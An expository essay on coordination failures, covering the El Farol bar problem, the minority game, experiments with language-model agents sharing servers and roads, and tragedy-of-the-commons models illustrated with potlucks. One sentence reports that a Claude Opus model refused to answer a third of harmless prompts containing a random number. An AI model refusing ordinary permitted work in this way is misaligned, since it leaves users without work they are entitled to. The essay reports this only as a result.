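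Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics*, found systematic mismatches of this kind. Their rules forecast attendance as a weighted sum of recent attendance, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The weights usually add up to less than one, so most rules forecast too few people. If people look back two weeks and use the more accurate of two rules, the steady-state equation gives an attendance of about 71 when capacity is 60. The same 71 people would keep going to an overcrowded bar every week because the better of their two rules still forecasts fewer than 60. In the equivalent potluck, 29 guests would bring a dish every week when the dinner needed 40.

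Average attendance can also differ from capacity when people have many rules to choose from. In *El Farol Revisited*, Luş, Aydın and colleagues gave everyone the same pool of 76 predictors. People kept a predictor until it led them to a wrong decision, then drew another at random. Average attendance was always near capacity, but it matched capacity only when the bar could hold exactly half the population. It was below capacity for larger bars and above it for smaller ones.

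Luş and colleagues suggest that the group converges to a "perceived" capacity, but this describes the result more than it explains it. A likely reason is that when attendance is close to a capacity of 60, about 60 people draw a new predictor after a crowded night, but only about 40 do so after a quiet one. Attendance should therefore fall further than it rises.

This experiment also helps answer a question Arthur left to his readers: what would happen if everybody had the same set of predictors? If they all used the one with the best record, they would all act alike. But people in the shared-pool experiment drew predictors from the pool at random, so they usually acted on different ones. People therefore have to use different rules, but they can choose them from the same set.

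### The minority game

Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* simplifies the bar problem into the minority game, which makes fluctuations around the average easier to study. An odd number of agents, N, each choose side 0 or side 1, and the less crowded side wins. The two sides are equivalent, so random rules favor neither, and the average attendance on each side is about N/2 without any adjustment by the agents.

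Agents know which side won each of the last m rounds, but not by how much. If m is 2, there are four possible histories, and a rule is a table that gives a choice for each of them:

| Last two winning sides | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If agents remember the last m rounds, there are 2ᵐ possible histories. A rule picks a side for each history, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 2ᵐ, which is 16 for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and more than four billion for m = 5. Each agent draws a few rules at random before the game, usually two, and keeps them until the end. After every round, each rule that would have picked the winning side earns a point, even if the agent did not use it. The agent then plays its highest-scoring rule, tossing a coin to break ties. For example, rules A and B both pick 0 after the history 01,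 so an agent with these two rules always chooses 0 there. The rules differ after 00, so the agent's choice depends on which has more points.

The standard deviation of the number of agents on one side measures the fluctuations. With 101 agents, it is about 5 if everyone tosses a coin and about 50 if they all move together. The best possible result is 0.5, when the sides always split 50 to 51 and take turns being larger. Many papers instead use the difference between the two sides, whose standard deviation is twice as large.

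Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated groups of 11 to 1,001 agents. They found that how a group does relative to coin-flippers depends almost entirely on one number, the ratio of possible histories to agents:

α = 2ᵐ/N

The group's behavior changes at a critical value of α, which is 0.3374 for a very large population with two rules per agent. To reach that value, 100 agents would need about 34 possible histories, close to the 32 that five rounds of memory (m = 5) provide. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) places a game of 101 agents just below the critical value at m = 5 (α = 0.316) and above it at m = 6 (α = 0.634). In simulations by Savit and colleagues, 101 agents did best at m = 6, although they already did better than agents choosing at random at m = 5. The small disagreement is not surprising, since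 the theory assumes infinitely many agents and memory comes only in whole rounds.

Well below the critical value, agents do worse than agents that choose by coin flip. They have also exploited all the predictive information in the histories they can see. After any of these histories, each side wins half the time, so no agent can win more than half of its rounds.

Above the critical value, one side wins more often than the other after some histories, and some agents win more than half the time. Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, found that some agents eventually use only one of their two rules. The fluctuations are smallest near the critical value, where the equations of Challet and colleagues imply that they fall to about a third of the coin-flipping level in a very large group. As α rises further, an agent's two random rules can no longer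 fit so many histories, and the agents' choices become nearly random.

The same critical value applies to the bar if the rules recommend going as often as capacity allows. When memory is short, rules that recommend going slightly more or less often than that reduce the fluctuations in attendance, so the rules that are best for average attendance don't always minimize the fluctuations around it.

Yeung and Zhang report a surprising result by Andrea Cavagna that the fluctuations hardly change if agents all see the same made-up random history instead of the real one. So the signal does not have to contain any information about the past, although agents still learn from past results by scoring their rules after every round. The fluctuations depend on everyone seeing the same signal and having rules that respond to it differently. At a potluck, even the weather could serve as the signal if some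 guests cooked on wet days and others on dry ones.

### Crowds and anti-crowds

Savit and colleagues explain why a large group with a short memory does so badly. The first time a particular history occurs, the agents split roughly evenly. If side 1 wins, every rule that recommends 1 after this history gains a point, so agents who hold such a rule tend to use it the next time the history occurs. When each agent has two random rules, about three quarters of them hold at least one that recommends 1, so about three quarters of the group chooses 1 and side 0 wins. This over-correction leaves the two kinds of rule with equal scores from this history again, and the cycle restarts, separately for each history.

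Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, give a way to calculate the size of the swings. Agents using the same rule form a crowd, because they always act together. Agents using the exact opposite rule form an anti-crowd, which cancels the crowd one for one. Only the difference between the two moves the total:

variance = ¼ × the sum of (crowd − anti-crowd)² over all pairs of opposite rules

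For m = 2, eight of the 16 rules are enough to represent the game. They form four opposite pairs, and rules from different pairs agree after exactly half of the histories, so the pairs' movements are uncorrelated. If 101 agents each draw two of the eight rules, the expected numbers using each one are:

| Pair of rules | Crowd | Anti-crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
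| Second best and second worst | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Third best and third worst | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Middle two | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 |

Every agent who holds the best rule uses it, while only agents who drew the worst rule twice use the worst one. The standard deviation is about 14.5, nearly three times the figure for agents who flip coins.

Each extra round of memory doubles the number of representative rules and roughly halves the variance. The standard deviation falls to 10.3 for m = 3 and 7.3 for m = 4. Beyond m = 4, the calculation becomes unreliable because it assumes that agents are spread evenly over the rules. With more rules, some agents hold two poor ones and form an anti-crowd that offsets the agents with good ones, which is why the group does best at an intermediate memory. With a very long memory, few pairs of agents hold the same or opposite rules, so agents act almost independently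 and the standard deviation returns to about 5.

The formula also implies that, if memory stays at two rounds, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of agents. For 1,001 agents it is about 143, compared with 16 for agents that choose at random. To stay near the critical value, agents need one more round of memory each time the group doubles. Inviting more people to a potluck could therefore make the mismatch per guest larger than it would be if everyone chose at random, even if the newcomers' rules are as varied as everyone else's.

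### When different rules do not help

Different forecasting rules can lead to the same decision. Arthur lists seven predictors and their forecasts from one sequence of attendance figures. Three quite different methods forecast attendance of 22, 29 and 35, but people using any of the three would go. Overall, four of the seven forecasts lead to going and three to staying home. The number of methods in a group therefore overstates its diversity. A better measure is how often people who use different methods make the same choice.

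Giving each agent more rules can also make the group less diverse. In a game with 1,001 players and m = 5, Challet and Zhang raised the number of rules per player from two to nine, and the average success rate generally fell. With more rules each, more agents hold the currently best rule, or one close to it, so the crowds get bigger. Challet and Marsili note that any single agent would gain from having more rules, but above the critical value everyone does worse if they all have more.

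According to Yeung and Zhang, the critical ratio rises by about one half for each additional rule. A group of 100 agents with six rules each would need about 234 histories, which takes eight rounds of memory. With 23 rules each, it would need ten rounds. Arthur's predictors used attendance figures rather than a record of winning sides, so these numbers don't apply to them directly. But they do suggest that a large choice of rules helps a group correct a biased average and can also make its fluctuations worse.

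How agents score their rules matters too. Challet and colleagues give the example of a night when 59 people go to the bar. A forecast of 61 is nearly perfect but keeps its user at home even though the bar is not overcrowded, whereas a forecast of 5 is far off but leads to the right decision. Cohen and Restrepo found that when people chose the rule with the smallest forecasting error, having more rules to choose from led them all toward nearly the same one, and attendance could swing between nobody and everybody. When people instead chose the rule with the most correct decisions, fluctuations tended to shrink as the number of rules and the length of memory increased, but they stayed large unless both were very large.

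The weighted-majority method poses a similar risk when agents use it to forecast one another, because it shifts each agent toward its most accurate predictor.

Giving each agent two exactly opposite rules does not help either. Challet and Marsili found that a group of such agents never did better than one whose members chose at random, whatever the ratio of histories to agents. In the ordinary game, some agents' two rules happen to agree after a given history, so their choice is fixed and the others can adapt to it, but this cannot happen when every agent's rules are opposite.

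### Keeping agents different

Several changes to the learning rule reduce crowding without a central planner. Cohen and Restrepo let agents who were doing badly draw a new memory length, a new number of rules, and new rules to match. Attendance moved closer to capacity, especially where the swings had been large. Cohen and Restrepo attribute the improvement to greater variety among the agents, not to better forecasts.

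Challet and Zhang regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best one. The fluctuations shrank over time when they changed one of the copy's rules at random, but exact copies filled the population with clones and caused "tremendous waste". Imitating whoever has done best lately is natural at a potluck, so the result with exact copies is probably the more worrying one for real groups.

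Agents can also respond less sharply to their scores. Yeung and Zhang describe a version in which agents favor their better rule instead of always using it. Below the critical value, a weaker preference leads to smaller fluctuations once the game has settled. This is much like lowering the fraction of a shortage that each guest tries to correct.

Correcting a scoring error also helps. When 101 agents split 51 to 50, each of the 51 losers gives a point to any unused rule that recommended the other side. But if one of them had switched, that side would have had 51 agents and lost. Agents therefore overrate their unused rules, which encourages pointless switching. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, show that both the group and its individual members do better when agents allow for their own effect on the total, even though that effect is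 tiny in a large group.

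## Do language-model agents avoid the mismatch?

Language-model agents mostly don't avoid the mismatch. In experiments so far, groups of them have usually done worse than agents choosing at random, largely because copies of one model with the same information tend to make the same choice. Nearly all of these experiments use the mirror-image game, where overload corresponds to shortage and idle capacity corresponds to excess.

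### Everyone switches at once

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one computing job and four rounds to get it processed. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. All agents chose at the same time, and a lottery decided which requests an overloaded server accepted. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with instructions to complete their own job.

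In one condition, agents could see how many requests each server had received, accepted and rejected in the previous round. All 12 groups then did exactly the same thing:

| Round | Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 2 at B |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 at A |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 at B |

The last two jobs went through in round 4, although the servers together could have finished all 16 in two rounds. The counts showed that the other server had been idle, which gave every agent the same good reason to switch, so they over-corrected as a group. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

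Larger groups behave similarly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day. A trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini and could see their own last five trips. With no other information, 99 percent of them changed roads each day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. Publishing the previous day's travel times cut the average to 71 minutes. Naming the less crowded road cut it to 64, because only about half of the agents followed the tip. If the agents had chosen by coin toss, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

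One experiment, reported in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), closely resembles the potluck. In groups of 2 to 17, each agent submitted a number, and the group tried to make the total match a hidden target. The target stayed the same throughout a game, so the agents didn't have to forecast demand. After each round they learned whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. The researchers compared several models, all now old, with people who had played the same games in an earlier study.

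The results give a direct estimate of the total response, K. On average, groups of people corrected 77 percent of the last error, and groups of agents corrected 139 percent, which is too much but still below the 200 percent at which swings stop shrinking. Over-correction therefore cannot fully explain the agents' slow convergence. With K = 1.39, an error of 100 should fall below 1 within five rounds. Yet in games with ten or more players who were told the size of the error, Llama 3.3 used all 15 available rounds every time without a prompt to reason step by step, and adding that prompt barely helped. DeepSeek-V3 corrected only 52 percent of the error in these large groups, less than people did, and still needed 14.7 rounds on average, compared with 11.1 for people.

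The agents' constant switching probably contributes too. In the large groups, 19 percent of people kept the same number for an entire game, while no agent did. Staying put has the same effect as the tokens that Radziszewska and colleagues proposed, because fewer players respond to each error. If every player keeps adjusting by a slightly different amount, the total is unlikely to land exactly on the target. Knowing the size of the error also helped people far more than it helped the agents. In groups of two or three, it cut the rounds people needed from 9.3 to 4.3, whereas many models did worse when they had this information.

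### Correct information can crowd a server

In their main experiment, Ezaki and colleagues took server A out of service for two rounds, then restored it to its full capacity of six. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable when the jobs expired. Agents had to discover that A was working again without all rushing to it at once.

Telling agents that A might recover made a large difference. With the request counts on display, Luna missed 61 percent of deadlines under the basic instructions and 7 percent when the instructions included a 69-word description of how recovery worked. A reminder of existing rules of similar length reduced the figure only to 52 percent. In a controlled version, code sent every agent to B for the first two rounds. Without the description, none of the next 1,152 choices went to A. With the description and a more detailed status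 report, 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A. Luna's groups completed more of the eight possible jobs in that round, 7.5 on average compared with 6.1 for Haiku's, because some of Luna's agents had stayed with B.

The researchers then tested what happens when everyone learns that A is working. Nine jobs remained, with one round to go, and each agent saw a record of a successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

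min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, but nine requests to A complete only six. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent 98 to 100 percent of their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 68 percent of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs.

If every agent had chosen A with a probability of 0.74, the groups would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. By my calculation from the same formula, even a fair coin would have given about 6.4, more than any of the five models achieved.

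Sending everyone to A is not an equilibrium either. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. The agents did not know that nine of them remained, but telling them did not solve the problem. Haiku still always chose A, while Luna moved toward A with one version of the status report and away from it with the other. The crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when there was time for another round.

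In the road experiment, a warning about crowding backfired. Ezaki and colleagues added to the tip that many drivers were expected to switch to the less crowded road, which might therefore become congested. About 96 percent of the agents then stayed on the crowded road, and the average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, anyone who switched alone from the crowded road would have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26, yet the groups were still stuck after 100 rounds. The agents had considered what others would do, but they all reached the same conclusion and stayed, which made the warning false. The warning moved Claude Haiku and Gemini agents in the same direction, though they did not converge on one road.

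People did much better than the agents. All-human groups of 20 stayed near an even split, whether they saw travel times or the tip with its warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

### A different number for each agent

Agents with the same model and prompt choose each action with the same probabilities. To make them differ, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. To test whether the numbers had to differ within a group, they showed all nine agents the same number in one condition and nine different numbers in another, drawn from the same set of 24. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

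| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The overall share of requests to A was almost the same in the last two columns, 74 and 73 percent for Sol, but the requests were distributed differently within groups. When Sol's agents shared a number, 17 of the 24 groups sent everyone to A, and the other seven sent most of their agents to B. Like the rule "bring a dish if it rains", a common number tends to lead everyone in a group to make the same choice.

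Sol seems to have treated the number as a cutoff. In another test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose B two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Including a number in the prompt didn't work for every model. Haiku chose A whatever the number was, and Luna sent only four of 216 requests to B. Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number.

An explicit rule worked for Haiku. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22, about two ninths, to use B and the rest to use A. Sol and Haiku followed this rule perfectly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the number of agents below the cutoff varied by chance, which a list assigning exactly two agents to B would prevent. When agents above the cutoff were free to choose, more than half of Luna's also chose B, and its average fell from 6.25 jobs with no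 rule to 5.25.

Giving agents different messages can have a similar effect to giving them different numbers. In the road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave the tip and warning to only some of 20 agents and showed the rest travel times. The average trip took 65 minutes when five agents were warned, compared with 71 when none were and 95 when all were. Agents who saw travel times favored the emptier road too much, while those who saw the warning avoided it, so their errors partly canceled out.

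### Are stronger models worse at sharing?

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report that language-model agents often requested more units of a resource than were available. They ran 43 experiments in which three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, while smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8 percent.

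Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their experiments varied several things at once, including the agents' personality prompts and the method of adding randomness to their choices. They also give no confidence intervals. The prompts alone could explain the gap between larger and smaller models. With three agents and a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25 percent for agents with a cautious personality to 89 percent for optimists.

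The 72.5 percent figure also seems inconsistent with another result. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models in a cluster whose members, on average, contributed to an overload in 21 percent of rounds. But overloading a capacity of two takes at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means that the average agent contributed in at least 54 percent of rounds. The 72.5 and 21 percent figures may come from different runs.

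As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson use agents that each make a request with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. These agents cause overload in 26 to 31 percent of rounds. The benchmark is a sensible target for an operator, but it is not an equilibrium for selfish agents, and the prompts told the language-model agents to maximize their own payoff. Each agent earned 1 for requesting when there was no overload or holding back when there was, and lost 1 otherwise.

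The equilibrium is easy to work out, though the following calculation is not Mori and Johnson's. Making a request pays if at most C − 1 of the other agents make one. Holding back pays if at least C + 1 of them do. If exactly C do, the agent loses either way. When all agents make a request with the same probability p, they are in equilibrium if the first two cases are equally likely. For three agents and a capacity of one, this means

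(1 − p)² = p²

so p is 1/2, and overload occurs in half of all rounds. For four agents and a capacity of two, the condition is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.653. Overload then has a probability of 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 57 percent.

| Agents | Capacity | Overload at p = C/N | Overload in symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 26% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 57% |

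In the middle row, an agent can never gain by holding back, because the other two agents cannot overload a capacity of two by themselves. In their appendix, Mori and Johnson also get 50 percent for the top row by maximizing the expected number of winners, but they keep the lower benchmark because they care about safety.

Selfish agents in equilibrium would overload the resource 57 percent of the time. The smaller models did about as well as that, and the larger ones did worse. But even an overload rate of 72.5 percent does not prove that the larger models reasoned badly. If three of the four agents make a request in every round, the resource is always overloaded, yet no agent could gain by switching alone.

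Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents built on very small models such as GPT-2. Each model reads recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. A program then adds up the probabilities that the model gives to numbers within capacity. If this sum is x, the agent requests access with probability

dx + (1 − d)(1 − x)

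Here d is the agent's disposition, where an agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and an agent with d = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication. The highest levels combine different models with learning, and the top level also lets agents form groups. The more sophisticated populations caused more overload when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less when it was above. The crossover was in about the same place with 11 and 15 agents.

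I think this crossover comes more from the dispositions than from intelligence. The dispositions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, so they average 1/2. If the models make similar forecasts, the formula gives an average request probability of 1/2, whatever x is. On average, about 3.5 of the seven agents therefore seek access whether the capacity is one or six, which overloads a small capacity and leaves much of a large one idle. Learning later splits the agents into two opposing camps, typically of three each, which would keep the average near the middle. Randomly chosen starting dispositions, which Johnson also tried, would average about 1/2 as well.

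The comparison has two other weaknesses. The lowest level, which did best when capacity was scarce, contains no language model, only agents that make requests at random with probability C/N. Johnson also ranks the levels by overload alone, so a population can rank well even if it leaves capacity idle.

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) put stronger and weaker models in the same minority game, so their payoffs can be compared directly. Some of the 11 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every agent saw which side had won each of the last three rounds.

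Their theory assumes that weaker agents lean slightly toward one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε, and that stronger agents choose the opposite side with probability q. If the stronger model's share of the group is f, the average lean toward the weaker agents' side is proportional to

2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

As long as this is positive, the stronger agents tend to be in the minority and win. It reaches zero when their share is

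f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Beyond this point, the stronger agents crowd one another. The threshold f* is lower for a more reliable model, which has a higher q. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts f* at 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11.

The results fit this quite well. Agents received 1 for winning a round and −1 for losing. A single Pro agent earned 0.11 more per round than the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents, there was no advantage, and with six, the Pro agents earned 0.33 less than the others. All-Pro groups lost 0.40 per agent per round and all-Flash-Lite groups lost 0.26, whereas agents choosing by coin flip would lose 0.25.

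But this is a small pilot, with one pair of models, one prompt and at most three runs per mixture. The single Pro agent's advantage has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be zero. The predicted threshold has a 95 percent range of 0.07 to 0.25. Six agents that move together are in the majority whichever side they choose, so the reversal doesn't show that Pro had predicted what the others would do. The loss may come from sharing a model rather than from the model's strength. A test with six copies of a mid-strength model could settle this.

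Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number. This made Pro's choices less alike in two of the three mixtures with several Pro agents, but it did not restore the advantage. Few choices seemed to depend on the number, much as with Luna and Haiku in the server experiment.

### Agents that talk or watch one another

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could walk around and send messages to others nearby. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. In all ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above this threshold.

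The agents reacted to crowding. Those inside the bar chose to stay in 76 percent of their moves when it was comfortable and 42 percent when it was crowded. But the longer an agent had been inside, the less likely it was to leave. In one additional run with a different starting arrangement, several groups discussed the matter and left together, which made the bar comfortable for those who remained.

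This is weak evidence on whether communication solves the problem, because the prompt did not give the agents a goal or mention the threshold. It only described the bar and, for agents inside, whether it was crowded. The agents gathered in groups before going in, but not when Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, so they were probably imitating what people do at bars.

Seeing other agents' past choices without being able to talk to them seems to worsen coordination. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played 20 rounds of El Farol. The group's total payoff, with later rounds counting for less, was 192 when agents could see only their own history and the previous round's attendance, and 125 when each could also see every other agent's past choices. The group would have earned 128 if no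 agent had ever gone to the bar, and about 820 if six had gone every round. However, the researchers had adjusted the prompt and the capacity in advance to produce swings in attendance, so the low scores are weak evidence of how agents would behave with a neutral prompt.

### Larger groups and repeated tests

The groups in these experiments are small, with 50 agents at most and often fewer than 12, so the results may understate the problem for large populations. In Chong and colleagues' all-Pro groups, the choices of any two agents had a correlation of 0.16. For 11 agents, this makes the swings about 1.6 times as large as those of 11 coin-flippers. With the same correlation, the swings in a group of 100 would be about four times as large as those of 100 coin-flippers. The correlation could change, however, since agents in a bigger group could see a different history or reason differently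 about the crowd.

A model's behavior can also change from one test to the next. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated the server test without the success record, the share of Luna's requests going to A ranged from 27 to 52 percent under the same conditions. The record had helped in earlier tests, but in the five-model test Luna's groups completed about 6.3 jobs without it, slightly more than with it. A request probability tuned to one of these results could therefore be wrong in the next test.

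## How does this differ from a tragedy of the commons?

When nine language-model agents all send their jobs to the same server, the crowding is a mistake because any one of them would do better by switching. A fishing fleet can catch too much without any boat making a mistake, since each may be doing the best it can given what the others do.

A mismatch between supply and demand is a coordination failure if it would disappear once every agent could forecast demand and the others' supply as well as possible, even though each still acted in its own interest. If the mismatch would remain, the agents' incentives cause it, as in a tragedy of the commons.

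Even an ideal group that forecasts as well as possible would sometimes have leftovers, because nobody can foresee every change in appetite. The group's supply should therefore be compared with the supply that would be best for the group given the same forecast, not with demand itself. If Enumula and Rao's guests only want supply to match demand at the dinner, their problem is a coordination failure, because good forecasts and an equal division of the work would remove the avoidable mismatch.

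### Overgrazing and overfishing

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The extra grazing counts as −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of it. He therefore keeps adding animals, as does everyone else, until the pasture is ruined. He would still gain by adding an animal even if he could predict exactly what the others would do.

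*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) had already analyzed fisheries in terms of rent, the value of the catch beyond the cost of catching it. Boats keep joining an open fishery as long as the average boat covers its costs, even though each new boat reduces the catch of the rest. Eventually the rent falls to zero. The group would earn more if boats stopped joining once another boat would add less to the value of the total catch than it costs to run.

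A pasture or a fishery usually has a stock, so today's use leaves less for tomorrow, whereas each potluck starts over. But the tragedy can occur without depletion. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, criticizes Hardin for treating physical exhaustion as the problem. Two fishers who race each other to the best spot can waste much of the fishery's value without depleting the fish. A potluck can therefore have the same incentive problem, which can lead to too little food or too much.

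### A potluck with too little food

Suppose each missing portion does harm worth L = 50, which the guests share equally, while each portion costs c = 2 to the guest who brings it. With N guests, each one bears L/N of the harm. A guest gains by bringing more food until

(L/N) × chance of a shortage = c

Let total demand be normally distributed with an average of 100 portions and a standard deviation of 10, however many guests share it. The last column is the cost of the food plus the expected harm from shortages.

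| | Chance of shortage | Total supply | Expected cost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 guests | 40% | 102.5 | 348 |
| 20 guests | 80% | 91.6 | 660 |
| Best for the group | 4% | 117.5 | 243 |

These guests know how demand behaves and how much the others will bring, and they still bring too little. The group of ten brings slightly more than average demand, so the problem would not show in its average gap. Larger groups do worse because each guest bears less of the harm. A group of 24 would bring 82.5 portions, but a group of 25 would bring nothing, because each guest's share of the harm would be 2, no more than the cost of a portion.

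Better information would help groups of ten or 20 guests, even though their problem is one of incentives. If they knew demand exactly, they would match it, because each missing portion would certainly cost each guest 5 in a group of ten or 2.5 in a group of 20, and bringing it costs only 2. They free-ride only because the last few portions will probably go to waste. With 25 or more guests, nobody would cook even if they all knew demand exactly.

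### A potluck with too much food

Now suppose that guests want credit for their cooking. Each earns r for every portion of their own food that people eat, and pays c for every portion they bring. If there is too much food, people eat from each dish in proportion to its size. A guest who brings q portions out of a total supply S therefore sees qD/S of them eaten, where D is demand. Bringing one more portion earns the guest about

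rD(S − q)/S²

Some of this is credit taken from other guests, whose food people now leave on the table. Setting it equal to c, and letting all guests bring the same amount, gives

S = (r/c) × (N − 1)/N × D

as long as this is at least D. With ten guests and r/c = 2, supply is 80 percent above demand. If demand is 100, c is 1 and r is 2, each guest brings 18 portions, sees ten of them eaten, and earns 2. If each had brought ten portions, they would all have earned 10. As the group grows, supply approaches 200 portions, at which point the average portion earns only what it costs, as in Gordon's fishery.

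Knowing demand exactly would help in the free-riding potluck, but here the guests would still knowingly bring 80 percent too much every week.

### When a full bar is the bad outcome

Good coordination can also lead a group to a tragedy of the commons. Suppose that if n people go to a bar, each gains 60 − n compared with staying at home. People keep going until there is almost nothing left to gain, so in equilibrium about 60 go. This matches attendance to capacity, but the people at the bar are no better off than those at home. If only 30 went, each would gain 30, for a total of 900.

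Payoffs in market-entry games typically fall steadily too, so players who reached equilibrium in those experiments coordinated on an outcome that earned them little. In Duffy and Hopkins' game, two entrants together earned 40 cents more than if they had stayed out. Under the same payoff rule, a single entrant would have earned $2.20 more.

The result depends on how crowding affects people. In a bar that is equally pleasant with any number up to 60, the group does best with 60 people, and people would keep to the host's posted list of 60 names. In the bar where crowding hurts gradually, the host should draw 30 names and would need a guard to keep others out, since a thirty-first visitor would gain 29 by entering.

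If attendance also varies from week to week, the group's average gain in the second kind of bar is

average attendance × (60 − average attendance) − variance of attendance

The first part reflects incentives, which push average attendance up to 60, where this part equals zero. The second part is the additional loss from poor coordination. If 100 people each go independently with probability 0.6, the variance of attendance is 24, so the group ends up slightly worse off than if the bar did not exist.

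### The common-pool experiments

Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), in *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*, tested the commons problem in the laboratory. In each round, eight players divided tokens between a private account and a shared resource. A token in the private account paid 5 cents. If the group put X tokens into the resource, it paid out

23X − X²/4

cents in total, and each player received a share in proportion to their tokens. The resource started afresh every round, like a potluck.

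The group earned most when the players put in 36 tokens, or 4.5 each, which gave them 324 cents more than the private account would have paid. In equilibrium, each player put in eight tokens and the group gained only 128 cents, or about 40 percent of the maximum. Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) describe a harsher prediction, in which users consider only the average return. They would keep adding tokens until the resource paid no more than the private account, which happens at 72 tokens in this game and leaves no gain.

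Players started each round with either 10 or 25 tokens. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports that groups whose players had 10 tokens gained 37 percent of the maximum on average, close to the equilibrium prediction. The equilibrium is the same with 25 tokens, but those groups gained −3 percent, so they would have done slightly better by ignoring the resource.

Even in the ten-token groups, individual players rarely put in eight tokens. Players repeatedly put in more until the return fell sharply, then cut back until it recovered. Some said afterwards that they had put in everything whenever the last round's return was above 5 cents. According to EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, others cut back when the return was high because they expected it to attract everyone else. Investment also rose and fell repeatedly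 in Peter Deadman's simulations, which Ostrom describes, where computer agents followed simple rules of this kind.

Saijo, Feng and Kobayashi (2017), in *Common-Pool Resources are Intrinsically Unstable*, explain the pulsing as over-correction. If players expect the others to repeat their last choices, the best reply is to put in

36 − (the others' total)/2

tokens, within the limits of zero and ten. Suppose the group starts at the ideal total of 36. Every player then puts in ten, for a total of 80. In the next round, every player puts in one, then ten again, and so on. On average, the group would lose 16 cents a round compared with leaving the resource alone.

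The same mechanism operates in a potluck where each guest tries to fill the whole gap alone, but a player in the commons game cuts back by only half a token for each extra token from the others. Swings therefore start to grow at four players, rather than at three as in the potluck. Saijo and colleagues prove that four players are enough for instability in a wide class of commons games, as long as players have enough tokens that the limits don't constrain their choices.

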